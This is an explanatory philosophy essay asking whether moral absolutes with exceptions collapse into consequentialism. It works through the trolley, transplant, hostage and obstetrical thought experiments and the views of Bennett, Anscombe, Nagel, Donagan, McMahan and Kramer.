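# Do moral absolutes with exceptions turn back into consequentialism?

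## The question, and three things a return to consequentialism could mean

A moral absolute is a rule that forbids a certain kind of act whatever the results of obeying it. The standard example is the rule against murder, meaning the deliberate killing of an innocent person, someone who poses no threat to anybody. Many religious codes contain absolutes, and so does Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Kant wrote that it would be better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done.

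Few moral codes consist of absolutes alone. Most codes that forbid killing make an exception for self-defence, and many also need a way to rank their rules or break ties when every available act seems wrong. Critics argue that in unusual cases these additions lead people to decide by weighing results, which the absolute rules were meant to prevent. If the critics are right, absolutists and consequentialists disagree less than they think.

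### The main terms and three standard cases

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good or bad its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which measures results by people's happiness or welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, among them that pleasure is the only good and that everyone's pleasure counts equally. A theorist can reject most of these claims and remain a consequentialist, but must still hold that rightness depends only on results.

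Deontology is the view that morality requires or forbids some acts for reasons other than their results. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on other people, while a deontologist thinks that having promised can be a reason in itself. Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast in *War and Massacre*, where the utilitarian looks first at what will happen and the absolutist looks first at what one is doing.

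Most of the modern debate relies on a few invented emergencies. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of Transplant, from *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up and declines to give up his life for them. The surgeon could cut him up anyway and save all five.

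Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate. A utilitarian has trouble agreeing, at least if the story guarantees that the transplants will work and that nobody will find out. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should operate, and add that moral intuitions formed in ordinary life are a poor guide to such an unrealistic case. Others revise their theory so that it forbids the operation.

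Most people find a constraint in Transplant, a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when doing the act would produce more good. Someone whose goal was to minimize murders would commit one to prevent two, but a constraint against murder forbids even that. Douglas Portmore makes this the defining test in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, where a moral view contains such a restriction if it forbids an act even to stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Philosophers call the reason behind a constraint agent-relative because it refers to the person acting. For example, my reason is to avoid killing anyone myself, rather than to reduce the number of killings.

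Constraints do not rule out every act that leads to an innocent person's death. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philippa Foot introduced the case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her version, the driver of a runaway tram makes the choice, and she thought it obvious that he should steer towards the one.

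In Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge over the line next to a very heavy man. There is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push the man in front of it. Thomson, who called this case Fat Man, reported that everyone she asked said the bystander may not do this.

One person dies and five live in all three stories, so anyone who looks only at the deaths has to give the same answer each time, but most people don't. One common deontological explanation is that the surgeon and the man on the bridge would be using somebody's body to save the five, while the bystander at the switch would still save them if the side track were empty.

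Absolutism is the view that at least one constraint holds however bad the results of obeying it. So an absolutist about murder need not be a pacifist, may think it fine to turn the trolley, and may hold that many other rules have exceptions. Threshold deontology, or moderate deontology, is the view that a constraint holds until obeying it would be bad enough, and then gives way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates it with torture: someone with a threshold between two lives and a thousand may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand. Shelly Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, puts both views on one scale. On both, a constraint can forbid an act despite its good results, and the absolutist sets the threshold infinitely high.

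### The hostage case

Trolley cases are awkward for comparing these positions, because the absolutist can approve of turning the trolley. A case from Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992) separates them better. In a slightly simplified version, terrorists hold *n* hostages and will kill them all unless you murder one innocent person who is not among them. The terrorists will keep their word either way, and nothing else important depends on what you do. Ellis starts with one kidnapped man and ends with a hijacked plane carrying 400 people.

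Foot had already described a small version, in which a mad murderer, known to keep his promises, will kill two people unless we kill one. She used it to raise the worry that if only the number of lives mattered, anyone who wanted us to do something wrong would just have to threaten to do something worse.

In the hostage case the deaths at stake are themselves murders, so refusing results in *n* murders and complying results in one. A consequentialist therefore can't give a reply that is available in Transplant, that a killing is a worse event than a death from organ failure, perhaps worse than five such deaths.

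| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Either choice; the results are equal | Commit the murder | Commit the murder |
| Absolutist | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threshold deontologist | Refuse | Refuse | Murder permissible, perhaps required |

The consequentialist in the table considers only the number of deaths and counts them all equally. At *n* = 1 that leaves a tie, which almost any further effect would break, such as the encouragement that giving in would offer other kidnappers. At *n* = 2 the murder becomes a duty, since one death is better than two. Some consequentialists would reject this row. They let each person treat a murder of her own as a worse result than a murder by somebody else, so she can refuse at *n* = 2 as well. This raises the question of whether every moral theory could be rewritten as consequentialist.

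An absolutist refuses to murder one person to save *n* others, even when *n* is four million. A threshold deontologist also refuses when *n* is 1 or 2, so only a person's answers for large *n* show which of the two views they hold. Ellis supposes that most non-absolutist deontologists would permit the murder by the time *n* reaches 400, but it is notoriously hard for them to say where between 1 and 400 the answer changes, and why there. Kagan allows that the threshold could in principle be as low as five lives, though he expects anyone trying to match ordinary moral beliefs to set it extremely high.

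### Same verdicts, same procedure, same ground

Suppose someone whose moral code includes the rule "never murder" adds "unless it saves at least 400 lives". Whether the code has returned to consequentialism depends on what "returned" means, and it could mean at least three things.

A return to consequentialism could mean that the code gives the **same verdicts** as consequentialism, permitting and forbidding the same acts. The amended code agrees with consequentialism at *n* = 400 but not at *n* = 2, so in this sense it has returned only partway. Agreement in one dramatic case is weak evidence of general agreement, and a critic who alleges this kind of return needs to show how far the agreement extends.

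A return to consequentialism could mean the **same procedure**, in which the people who follow the code decide what to do by comparing results. Consequentialists themselves insist on separating this from the question of which acts are right. Bentham did not expect anyone to use his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism compares the principle of utility to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although no golfer works out the forces before a shot. A consequentialist may even conclude that most people should not calculate at all, because they would miscalculate.

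The last possibility is **same ground**, meaning that results ultimately justify the code, whatever form its rules take. Kagan distinguishes the factors that make an act right or wrong from the foundations that explain why those factors count. The two can differ, as in rule consequentialism, which judges an act by rules but selects those rules because their acceptance would have the best results.

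If a rule let doctors in cases like Transplant kill a patient for his organs whenever they believed it would do the most good, some would misjudge and kill for nothing, and people who knew of the rule would avoid hospitals. A rule consequentialist can therefore conclude that the best rule forbids the operation, even for a surgeon who is right about the benefits. This constraint is among the factors that determine whether an act is right, but only results justify it, so Kagan counts rule consequentialists as deontologists about factors and consequentialists about foundations.

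Conversely, someone can reach consequentialist verdicts from a principle she justifies on other grounds. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational and informed people who did not know their own place in society would choose a form of consequentialism. Someone could accept this form of consequentialism because such people would agree to it, and their agreement would then be her justification for it.

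A moral view can use a consequentialist procedure without having consequentialist verdicts or a consequentialist ground. One example is a doctor who decides in two steps. She first rules out every act that would be murder, because she thinks murder wrongs its victim whatever good it does. From the remaining acts, she picks the one that saves the most lives, because she thinks she owes help to each person in need and wants to fail as few of them as she can. In a case of Foot's, a drug is running short, one patient needs the whole supply, and five others each need a fifth of it. No option is murder, so she counts lives and treats the five. In Transplant, she rules out the operation before she counts, and the five patients die.

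In the morning she followed the same procedure a simple consequentialist would have. Her code still differs from consequentialism in its verdicts, because it forbids the transplant, and in its ground, because neither her ban on murder nor her reason for counting rests on the claim that only good results matter. Absolutism is compatible with such a code. According to a Pomona College lecture outline on Nagel's essay, the absolutist does not always object to bringing about better results, but denies that better results can justify certain acts.

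A defender of absolute rules may be troubled by one kind of return and not another, depending on what she wants the rules for. If she wants innocent people to be safe, only the verdicts matter, and a rule consequentialist who never lets a surgeon kill the young man may satisfy her. If she believes that the murdered man has a complaint of his own against his murderer, the reason behind the verdict matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, views that justify rules by their results have difficulty explaining why someone who breaks a rule has wronged the victim in particular, rather than just broken a useful rule.

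### Where results can get into a code

The most familiar way for consequences to enter a moral absolute is through an exception clause, the part of a rule that names cases the prohibition does not cover. The usual exception is self-defence, and the size of the threatened harm helps to decide whether it applies. Ellis remarks that a person may kill an attacker who unjustly threatens his life, if there is no other way to stop him, but commits murder if he kills someone to keep them from standing on his gouty foot. Size also matters under the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic teaching on which harm that one may never intend is sometimes permissible as a foreseen side effect. The good being pursued normally has to be large enough to justify the harm.

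An exception can also be part of the description of the forbidden act. Portmore gives the example of a ban on intentionally killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will without thereby producing at least 1,000 units of good. This rule is absolute in form, since nobody may ever break it, but applying it requires measuring results. The number of explicit exceptions in a moral code is therefore not a reliable guide to how much its verdicts depend on results.

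Rankings and tie-breaking rules apply when a code's main rules do not pick out a single act. Foot's tram driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so the duty not to kill does not settle where he should steer, and Foot concludes that he should do the least injury he can. Such conclusions commonly rely on aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people into a total that can outweigh another person's claim. Some deontologists refuse to aggregate and would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. A code can also give one duty lexical priority over another, so that no amount of the lower consideration outweighs the higher. Results then cannot decide between the two duties, though they may still decide between two acts that are equal under the higher duty.

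Threshold deontologists openly and deliberately let results count. In the hostage case, the threshold deontologist changes her answer only because *n* has grown.

Probability is easier to overlook, because in stories like Transplant everyone knows exactly what will happen. Suppose a mining company wants to set off an explosion that might knock the heavy man off his bridge and into the trolley's path. A rule against pushing him does not settle how large a chance of knocking him off is too large. Portmore describes one way to write the answer into the rule. If a murder is permissible only when it saves at least 1,000 lives, then taking a one-in-two chance of murdering someone is permissible only when it saves at least 500. That figure comes from multiplying a probability by a number of lives, which is also how a consequentialist works out the expected results of an act.

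## The argument that exceptions bring the weighing of results back

Results can matter in a moral code in several ways. Some critics make the stronger claim that they must matter, because absolute rules alone would require contradictory things.

Leslie Allan argues this way in *The Principle of Double Effect* (2015), an essay on his website Rational Realm. He imagines one case in which somebody will kill Y unless you steal a car, and another in which somebody will kill Y unless you kill Z. If you are responsible only for what you do, you can easily keep absolute rules against killing and stealing by refusing both demands, and the killer is to blame for Y's death. But if you are also responsible for what you allow, refusing to steal the car breaks the rule against killing, and stealing it breaks the rule against theft.

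Almost anyone would steal the car, because a death is much worse than a theft. Allan objects that a person who reasons like this has compared two outcomes and picked the better one. He regards that as utilitarianism under an "absolutist veneer" and calls codes that work this way pseudo-absolutist.

The second threat is harder for an absolutist. She might settle the first by ranking the rule against killing above the rule against theft, but no ranking helps when the same rule is on both sides. Counting lives does not help either, because this is the hostage case at *n* = 1. It would help at *n* = 10, and Allan says in a note that he finds it morally defensible to kill one person intentionally to save ten.

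With the point about repeated exceptions added, the critics' case looks like this:

1. The code forbids certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, in every possible situation.
2. Knowingly allowing a death is on a par with causing it, so a rule against killing covers both.
3. In some situations, therefore, every available act breaks an absolute rule.
4. People in those situations still have to act, so the code needs an exception, a ranking or a tie-breaking rule to guide them.
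5. Only a comparison of results can show which exception to make.
6. There is always another hard case, and each one adds an exception, until the rule forbids only the killings that a calculation of results would forbid.

If all of this is true, the code reaches the same verdicts as consequentialism by the same procedure. A critic can also make the argument without the claim about allowing deaths, by starting from emergencies so dire that most people want an exception even if they think killing is worse than letting die.

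Allan's own version does depend on that claim, and Nagel denies it. He concedes that an absolute ban on bringing about an innocent person's death would be incoherent. When medicine or lifeboats run short, some innocent person will die whatever anyone does, so such a ban would forbid every option. But absolutism, as Nagel understands it, forbids doing certain things to people. Someone who gives the only dose of medicine to one of two patients has not killed the other. So you can refuse to kill Z without breaking the rule.

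The absolutist also has the advantage that nearly all her absolute rules are prohibitions. Charlton (1994) points out in *Moral Absolutes* that a rule requiring a positive act does not require us to do it all the time. A person can usually keep any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Foot's tram driver is an awkward exception, since he can't avoid killing somebody.

### Bennett's obstetrical case

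The best-known attack on Nagel's kind of answer, Jonathan Bennett's *Whatever the Consequences* (1966), predates Nagel's essay. It starts from an emergency in the medical literature of its time. A woman in labour will certainly die unless a surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child. If he does not, he can deliver the child alive by Caesarean section after she dies.

Some people would decide by the details, such as whether the woman has other children or the child is gravely ill. The absolutist says that the obstetrician must never operate, because operating would be killing the child, whereas the woman's death would only be a consequence of not operating. Bennett accepts this description of the two options but asks why the difference should matter. He is arguing against those who think an ordinary conscience could find the rule reasonable, not against people who obey it simply because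 God commands it and who refuse to assess the command for themselves.

Bennett looks for the factors that could make us count a death as part of what someone did rather than as a consequence of it. These include how confident the person was that the death would follow, how inevitable it was, and whether he acted in order to bring it about. Bennett agrees that all of these matter morally, but thinks they apply equally to both deaths here. The obstetrician can be sure of either death, and he wants neither. He would crush the child's head only because he has no other way to remove the child from the woman's body.

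We sometimes call a death a killing because we already condemn someone's conduct. If a man hopes his enemy will walk off a cliff in the dark and silently watches him do it, we may well say that the man killed him. But if we call this a killing because we think the man acted wrongly, that label cannot be our reason for thinking so.

Only two differences remain. One is immediacy, meaning that the path from the surgeon's hands to the child's death is short and simple. Bennett cannot think of a plausible reason why that alone should matter. The other is that operating is doing something and not operating is refraining. To find out what this difference amounts to, he compares "Joe killed the calf" with "Joe let the calf die". In both cases the calf died, and Joe could have behaved in some way that would have saved it. His proposal is about the other ways Joe might have moved:

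- If Joe killed the calf, relatively few of those other movements would have led to its death.
- If Joe let the calf die, almost all of them would have.

In the same way, only a few precise movements by the obstetrician would kill the child, while the woman will die if he does almost anything else, such as writing up his notes.

Bennett argues that a difference in the number of fatal options doesn't matter morally. Suppose you condemn X for killing Y in the only way possible, then learn that there were two ways to do it, then three, then four. None of these corrections gives you a reason to think better of X. The step from killing to letting die is a very long series of such corrections, and Bennett says that adding them up doesn't help because they are the wrong kind of fact. He concludes that, authority aside, an absolute ban on killing the innocent is no more reasonable than an absolute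 ban on leaving a bucket in a hallway.

An absolutist will want to say that the obstetrician who refrains is refraining from something wrong. Bennett replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that killing the child would be wrong. He allows that letting someone die is usually easier to defend than killing, because a person who decides against killing has many other things he could do, and one of them will probably be acceptable. In the obstetrical case, though, the woman dies whichever of these alternatives the obstetrician chooses.

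### Is allowing a death on a par with causing it?

Bennett's account of the calf has a weakness. Imagine that Joe stands in a barn full of tripwires, where almost any step will start a slow machine that poisons the calf the next day. He can save it only by standing still. He walks across the barn, and the calf dies. Joe plainly killed it, even though the poisoning was not immediate. But by Bennett's count he merely let it die, because almost every other way of moving would also have led to its death.

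A natural explanation is that Joe started the process that killed the calf. The obstetrician's options differ in the same respect, since the labour is already killing the woman, while the child is in no danger until the surgeon begins. Bennett could still ask why it matters who started the process. But this difference is more substantial than the number of ways a person might have moved, and his example of the successive corrections does not address it.

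Foot disagreed that the two options are alike in what the obstetrician aims at. She thought crushing the skull was much too close to the child's death for anyone to treat the first as intended and the second as a side effect. If she is right, only the obstetrician who operates aims at something he cannot separate from a death. Bennett himself counts such a difference as morally significant.

Ordinary judgments do not clearly favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of Foot's cases. In one, the choice is between framing and killing an innocent man and letting five innocent people die in a riot. In the other, Trolley, a runaway trolley can be steered towards one person or left to hit five. Foot, Thomson and most readers think it wrong to kill the one man in the riot case but not in Trolley. If killing and letting die were equally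 bad and nothing else mattered, killing the one would be right in both cases. But if killing were so much worse that saving lives could never justify it, it would be wrong for the bystander in Thomson's version to turn the trolley.

James Rachels and Michael Tooley, whom Foot lists alongside Bennett in *Killing and Letting Die*, agreed with him that the distinction is morally irrelevant. Cartwright (1996), in *Killing and letting die*, holds that killing is worse in most cases but not in all. A single possible case in which the distinction could not justify refusing to kill would still refute an absolute ban. But the critics also want to show that such codes collapse into consequentialism, which would require the distinction to fail in every case. Even if Bennett's argument succeeds completely for the delivery-room case, it does not show that the surgeon in Transplant may cut up the young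 man.

### From one exception to an empty rule

Bennett sometimes writes as if a single exception were enough to turn an absolutist into a consequentialist. He imagines an absolutist who defends himself by saying that the woman's death is slightly less certain than the child's. Bennett replies that if the odds count, they have to be weighed against what is at stake, and then there could be a case for operating. The woman might be a healthy young widow with four children, almost certain to die without the operation, and the child might have hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Bennett, who calls absolutists "conservatives", says that anyone who would allow the killing in that case "is not a conservative but a consequentialist".

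The argument holds for someone who reaches the exception by weighing odds against benefits and would decide every other case the same way, but not for everyone who makes an exception. McConnell (1981) points out in *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases* that a deontologist can accept a normally evil act to prevent a greater evil in some cases without accepting it in all of them.

The critics therefore need the exceptions to accumulate. A code with exceptions gives the same verdicts on killing as consequentialism only if it permits exactly the killings that a calculation of results would permit. The code could permit many killings, including some that consequentialism permits, and still disagree with it about others.

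If we measure results only by counting deaths, most people's exceptions don't match *B*. Killing the young man in Transplant belongs to *B*, but few people would make an exception for it. Killing two murderous attackers to save one's own life is outside *B*, since two people die instead of one, but most codes that allow self-defence permit it. A more refined calculation might give the attackers' lives less weight, or include the fear that murderous surgeons would cause. The critics would then have to show that these refinements follow from the value of the results and were not added just to make the sets agree.

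Philosophy Now's *Why You Shouldn't Be A Person Of Principle* lists three obvious defences for someone whose principle gives the wrong answer in a hard case. She can deny that the case is an exception, rewrite the principle to exclude it, or say that a higher-ranking principle overrides it. If she keeps rewriting the principle, always because obedience would have bad results, *E* will grow towards *B*, and her rule will gradually come to permit what a calculation of results would.

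In Bennett's example of such a rule, an obstetrician follows "Do not kill innocent humans" except when only the child's death can save the mother. In those cases he kills the child only if it has hydrocephalus. Even then he refrains if the woman will die within a month anyway, or if she has severe chronic depression and no other child under eighteen. Each condition concerns how much good the operation would do. The obstetrician leaves some relevant facts out of the rule, such as whether the living child would be useful to medical research, because he fears that asking about them would corrupt his judgment. So he does not weigh results anew in each case, but results explain both what his rule includes and what it omits.

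Catholic theologians have had a similar argument about the rules against killing, stealing and adultery. Proportionalists hold that causing harm is wrong only when there is no proportionate reason for it, which in effect adds "unless there is a proportionate reason" to every such rule. The Jesuit theologian John Connery (1981) reports in *Catholic Ethics* that they support this by pointing to the exceptions the Church already accepts. They say the Church allowed killing in self-defence, in just wars and as capital punishment because there was a proportionate reason each time, and forbade killing the innocent because it found no such reason. To be consistent, it would have to give up that prohibition, at least in theory, if a proportionate reason appeared.

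Connery thinks this assumes what the proportionalists need to prove. A list of accepted exceptions does not show why anyone accepted them. He also notes that a proportionalist might never find a good enough reason for adultery or killing the innocent in a real case. She would then condemn the same acts as a traditional Catholic does, but for a different reason.

A rule can also become empty without becoming consequentialist. As Charlton observes, nobody disputes that wrongful killing is wrong, because that is a tautology. If a defender answers every hard case by adding "except where killing is justified", her rule becomes the same tautology. Consequentialists and absolutists can both accept it, since it leaves open what makes a killing justified.

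### Whether results trigger every exception

The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that only a comparison of results can show which exceptions to make. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian to whom some proportionalists trace their view, accepted some exceptions that depend on results. He held that one should normally return something left in one's keeping, but not a sword whose owner means to kill himself or somebody else. Other judgments of his went against the results as he saw them. Connery describes a case in which a pregnant woman is dying, and the only way to baptize the child is to cut her open, which would kill her. Aquinas did not deny that the child's eternal life mattered more than the mother's bodily life, but he still forbade the killing.

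The philosopher Alan Donagan tried to give an exception its own justification in *The Theory of Morality* (1977), a defence of the absolute rules of Jewish and Christian ethics. In a well-known story, which Foot also tells, a fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth, and floodwater rising behind him will drown everyone else. The others have a stick of dynamite, and Donagan suggested that they may use it. His reason was that people starting on a dangerous trip could reasonably agree that, if they had to choose, fewer of them should die rather than more, because the agreement improves each person's chances. He thought the exception might hold even without an actual agreement, provided they would all have accepted one if they had thought about it.

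Donagan changed the story to show that the exception rests on consent, not on the number of lives saved. In the new version, the trapped explorers can blast their way out only by killing two picnickers outside. The explorers would still save more lives than they took, but the picnickers never joined the expedition. Donagan expected that many people who would blow up the fat man would not kill the picnickers. A good way to test an exception is to keep the balance of results roughly constant, remove the other supposed ground, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, results alone were not enough to trigger the exception. Results still play a part in Donagan's version, since nobody would have agreed to a pact under which more of the party died.

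McConnell doubts that consent can justify such an exception. Ordinary morality does not usually accept that a victim's consent justifies killing him, and Donagan did not apply the idea consistently. In a case of Bernard Williams's, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free the rest if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one. The captives beg Jim to accept. Donagan said that Jim must refuse, partly because he can't know that the captain will keep his word. McConnell answers that the explorers can't be sure that the dynamite will save them either. He thinks a consequentialist could fairly suspect a "utilitarian escape clause" here. The suspicion is stronger when Donagan defends Abraham Lincoln's use of patronage to get the amendment abolishing slavery through the House of Representatives, because he gives no reason for that exception and the obvious reason is the good result.

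So an absolutist who makes exceptions has to say what justifies each one and why the same reason does not justify more of them. Lawyers have long used a similar standard. Richard Holton traces the maxim that the exception proves the rule, and quotes a judge who held that any exception that can be accounted for confirms the rule. If an exception based on consent survives McConnell's objections, it explains why killing the picnickers is still wrong, which an exception based on saving more lives does not.

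Defenders of other positions reject different steps of the argument. People who rank their rules, as in the first of Allan's cases, deny that a conflict between rules always calls for a comparison of results. Threshold deontologists accept that results trigger their exception, but deny that one such exception must lead to others until the rule is empty. McConnell warns them that if a clause about disasters overrides the other rules in every conflict, the code will give the same verdicts as utilitarianism, and if nothing settles such conflicts, people will be left without an answer. A threshold is meant to avoid both problems.

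Strict absolutists refuse to make the first exception. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher and one of the best-known modern defenders of absolute prohibitions, wrote that anyone who thinks it is an open question whether to have an innocent person judicially executed "shows a corrupt mind". When an audience asked her about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war, she objected to the assumption that the government could only comply or openly refuse. It might, for instance, pretend to comply while arranging for the man to escape.

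Bennett replies that this confuses the claim that executing the innocent could not be right in any possible situation with the claim that no situation in which it would be right is at all likely to occur. Someone who holds only the second claim has considered the execution and rejected it because of how the world happens to be. Evidence about the chances of averting a war could therefore change her mind, while a strict absolutist would consider that evidence irrelevant.

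## Strict absolutism: prohibitions without exceptions

Several strict absolutists hold that a person is at fault if evidence about the consequences could persuade her to kill an innocent person, even if she decides not to. They give different reasons for this view, some of which a consequentialist could accept.

### Why readiness to calculate counts as a fault

Kant was suspicious of people who look for exceptions to moral rules, since they usually stand to gain from finding one. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a human tendency to quibble with strict laws of duty because they get in the way of what we want.

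In a notorious essay of 1797, Kant imagined a murderer asking whether your friend, whom he means to kill, is in your house. Kant held that you must not lie even then. If your friend has slipped out unnoticed, your lie could send the murderer to him, and Kant would hold you responsible for the death. He would not blame you if you told the truth and the murderer used it to kill your friend.

Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She contrasted it with Jewish and Christian ethics, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Her examples include killing the innocent, treachery, idolatry and punishing one person for what another did. She thought these prohibitions were strict so that fear or hope about consequences would not tempt anyone to break them. A person who considers the consequences before deciding whether to kill has given up that protection,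 even if they then decide not to.

Anscombe also thought that a prohibition could be too broad. In *War and Murder* (1961), she accused pacifists of teaching people to see no difference between killing the innocent and killing anyone else. People who believe this but decide they have to fight will conclude that they must do wrong anyway, and may see no reason to spare civilians.

The logician Peter Geach gave a religious argument for absolute prohibitions in *God and the Soul* (1969). He thought we can know by reason that practices such as lying and adultery are generally harmful, and that people do best not even to think of resorting to them. By itself, this would support only a rule of thumb. But Geach argued that when we recognize such a fact, God is making his law known to us, and that we cannot sensibly set our own judgment about exceptions against God's. On this view, the rule's good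 results are evidence that God commands it, and God's command makes it absolute.

Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) argues for absolute prohibitions on secular grounds. He thought we should be able to justify to a person whatever we do to them. You can explain to someone in a burning building why you are leaving him there to rescue several others, but you cannot in the same way explain to a prisoner why you are pulling out his fingernails to get the names of his friends. Nagel stopped short of the strictest conclusion. He allowed that it may become impossible to keep to the absolute rule when the stakes are overwhelming and nearly certain, though he doubted that breaking it would then be free of guilt.

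The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology cites Anscombe, Geach and Nagel for the view that even contemplating an evil act can implicate a person. This view is more plausible as a criticism of people who treat murder as one of their options. It can't apply to everyone who thinks about such acts, because a teacher can discuss the Transplant thought experiment in class without doing wrong.

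Consequentialists can accept the argument from temptation, since they have reason to discourage people from calculating when they are likely to get it wrong. Nagel's argument goes further, because the prisoner would still have his complaint about his fingernails even if the interrogator had calculated perfectly. *Are deontological constraints irrational?* traces most deontologists' basic conviction to St Paul's teaching against doing evil so that good may come. One of its examples is sending a worker to certain death to repair a fault that has interrupted a World Cup broadcast for a billion viewers.

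### How a strict code can be consistent

Strict absolutists try to avoid forbidding every option at once. They keep their list of rules short and make each rule a prohibition, which a person can usually obey by doing nothing. They also apply the rules only to what a person does intentionally.

The restriction to intentional acts helps Foot's tram driver, who will kill somebody on either track but does not have to aim at anyone's death. He can steer away from the five without wanting to hit the one, and would be glad if the one escaped. Even when a person cannot avoid causing a death, she can always avoid intending it as a goal or a means.

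A code like this leaves much undecided, which its defenders see as an advantage. Geach, who thought lying absolutely wrong, admired a story about St Athanasius. The saint was rowing on a river when his persecutors, who did not recognize him, asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed on. The rule against lying prohibited a false answer but left him to work out what to say instead.

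In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) considers different ways an absolutist might formulate the ban on killing. He writes that a plain ban on killing the innocent is "doubtfully coherent", since there could be cases in which a person will kill someone innocent whatever she does. The obvious repair is to forbid killing the innocent whenever some other option is available. That removes the contradiction, but the ban then doesn't apply to a tram driver who will kill someone innocent on either track, so he needs some other principle to choose between them.

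McMahan thinks the repaired ban is also too strict, because it covers deaths that nobody intends. In his example, bombers are about to take off and destroy a city of 100,000 innocent people. You can destroy their base first, but one innocent person nearby will die as a side effect. The ban forbids destroying the base. It would also rule out every war we are ever likely to fight, though it might permit one at sea or in outer space, where no innocent people would be killed.

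A rule that forbids only the intentional killing of the innocent avoids this result and comes closest to Anscombe's own. McMahan objects that it makes too much depend on intention. Under it, you may destroy the base, but if the only way to save the same city is to kill one innocent person as a means, you must let all 100,000 die.

He also objects to the rule's reliance on innocence. Suppose a person is innocent if he bears no moral responsibility for the threat he poses. One man threatens a crowd because somebody drugged him, and another threatens a few people and is very slightly responsible. The rule would never allow you to kill the drugged man, however many people he was about to kill, but it might allow you to kill the other. The difference in responsibility seems too small to justify treating them so differently.

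Anscombe could reply that she uses "innocent" differently, to mean people who are not harming anyone, so the drugged man is not protected. McMahan accepts that on this definition a person is either innocent or not, and turns to the problem of people who might or might not be a threat. His objections are about whether anyone should believe the narrow rule, and they leave it consistent. An absolutist who has already accepted the loss of a city will not find them decisive.

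### When two absolute duties conflict

Codes that include absolute duties to do things are harder to keep consistent than codes made up only of prohibitions, because those duties can conflict with each other or with a prohibition. Allan's essay on double effect contains an example of each. In one, two promises conflict, and in the other, obeying one's father conflicts with not killing.

Suppose a father orders his son to kill a neighbour. If the son must always obey his father and must never kill, he will do wrong either way. Ranking the rules could resolve the conflict, but Aquinas's solution is simpler. He held that nobody owes obedience to an order that conflicts with God's law, so the son never had a duty to obey this one. This limit on obedience does not depend on comparing results, so the son should refuse even if his father will otherwise kill two neighbours himself.

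Conflicting promises are more difficult, because each promise would have been acceptable alone. Suppose you have promised to attend two friends' weddings, which are on the same day in different countries. If promises bind absolutely, you will do wrong whichever wedding you attend.

Aquinas held that a person can be trapped between two wrongs only through some fault of his own. He discussed a man who has a duty to do a good deed but does it to win admiration. The man sins if he acts from that motive and sins if he neglects his duty, but he can escape by giving up the motive. Donagan used the same idea in *The Theory of Morality* to defend the consistency of absolute rules. If someone makes two promises that conflict, Donagan argued, he should not have made the second without checking that he could keep both. Had he obeyed the rules all along, he would not now have conflicting duties.

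This answer shows that the code is consistent, but not which wedding to attend. You could try to do the lesser wrong, and if you can identify it only by asking which friend will suffer more, consequences decide the matter after all. But you could also ask which promise was more solemn, or which friend you promised first.

Some conflicts seem to be nobody's fault. You may have promised to attend two weddings a week apart, and then a storm forces the first couple to postpone theirs to the day of the second. A defender of Donagan can say that both couples understood your promises to depend on such things not happening. Geach relied on God, which a secular absolutist can't do. He argued in *The Virtues* (1977) that a rational God does not command the impossible, and that providence can ensure that no blameless person ever has to choose between two forbidden acts. He admitted that we can describe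 such a situation without contradiction, but he didn't expect it to occur, and he thought that belief in God should affect what we expect.

### Kramer's absolute duties that a person should sometimes break

Matthew Kramer, a philosopher of law at Cambridge, thinks that absolutists don't need to explain away conflicts between duties. On his view, a person can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Both duties still bind her, so whichever she breaks, she wrongs somebody and must make amends. The more she would have to do to make amends, the more stringent the duty.

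Kramer therefore distinguishes two senses in which a prohibition can be absolute:

- It is *weakly absolute* if it binds everyone in every possible situation.
- It is *strongly absolute* if it is also more stringent than any duty that could ever conflict with it.

When a more stringent duty conflicts with a weakly absolute prohibition, breaking the prohibition is the best thing a person can do. Kramer calls such an act "morally optimal", but insists it is still wrong.

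His main example is torture carried out to appease people who demand it. Fifteen thugs break into Melvin and Miranda's home, tie Miranda down, and order Melvin to torture her with lit cigarettes and an electric-shock device. If he refuses, they will torture her themselves, for longer and with worse methods. They have raided other couples' homes and kept their word each time. Miranda begs Melvin to do it, and he does.

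Kramer designed the case to remove the usual explanation of why torture is wrong. Robert Nozick argued that sacrificing one person for the good of others fails to respect that he has only one life. But nobody sacrifices Miranda for anyone else, and she suffers less because of what Melvin does. Kramer does not think her consent makes the torture permissible, since she gives it under extreme duress, but he agrees that her interests and wishes mostly count in Melvin's favour.

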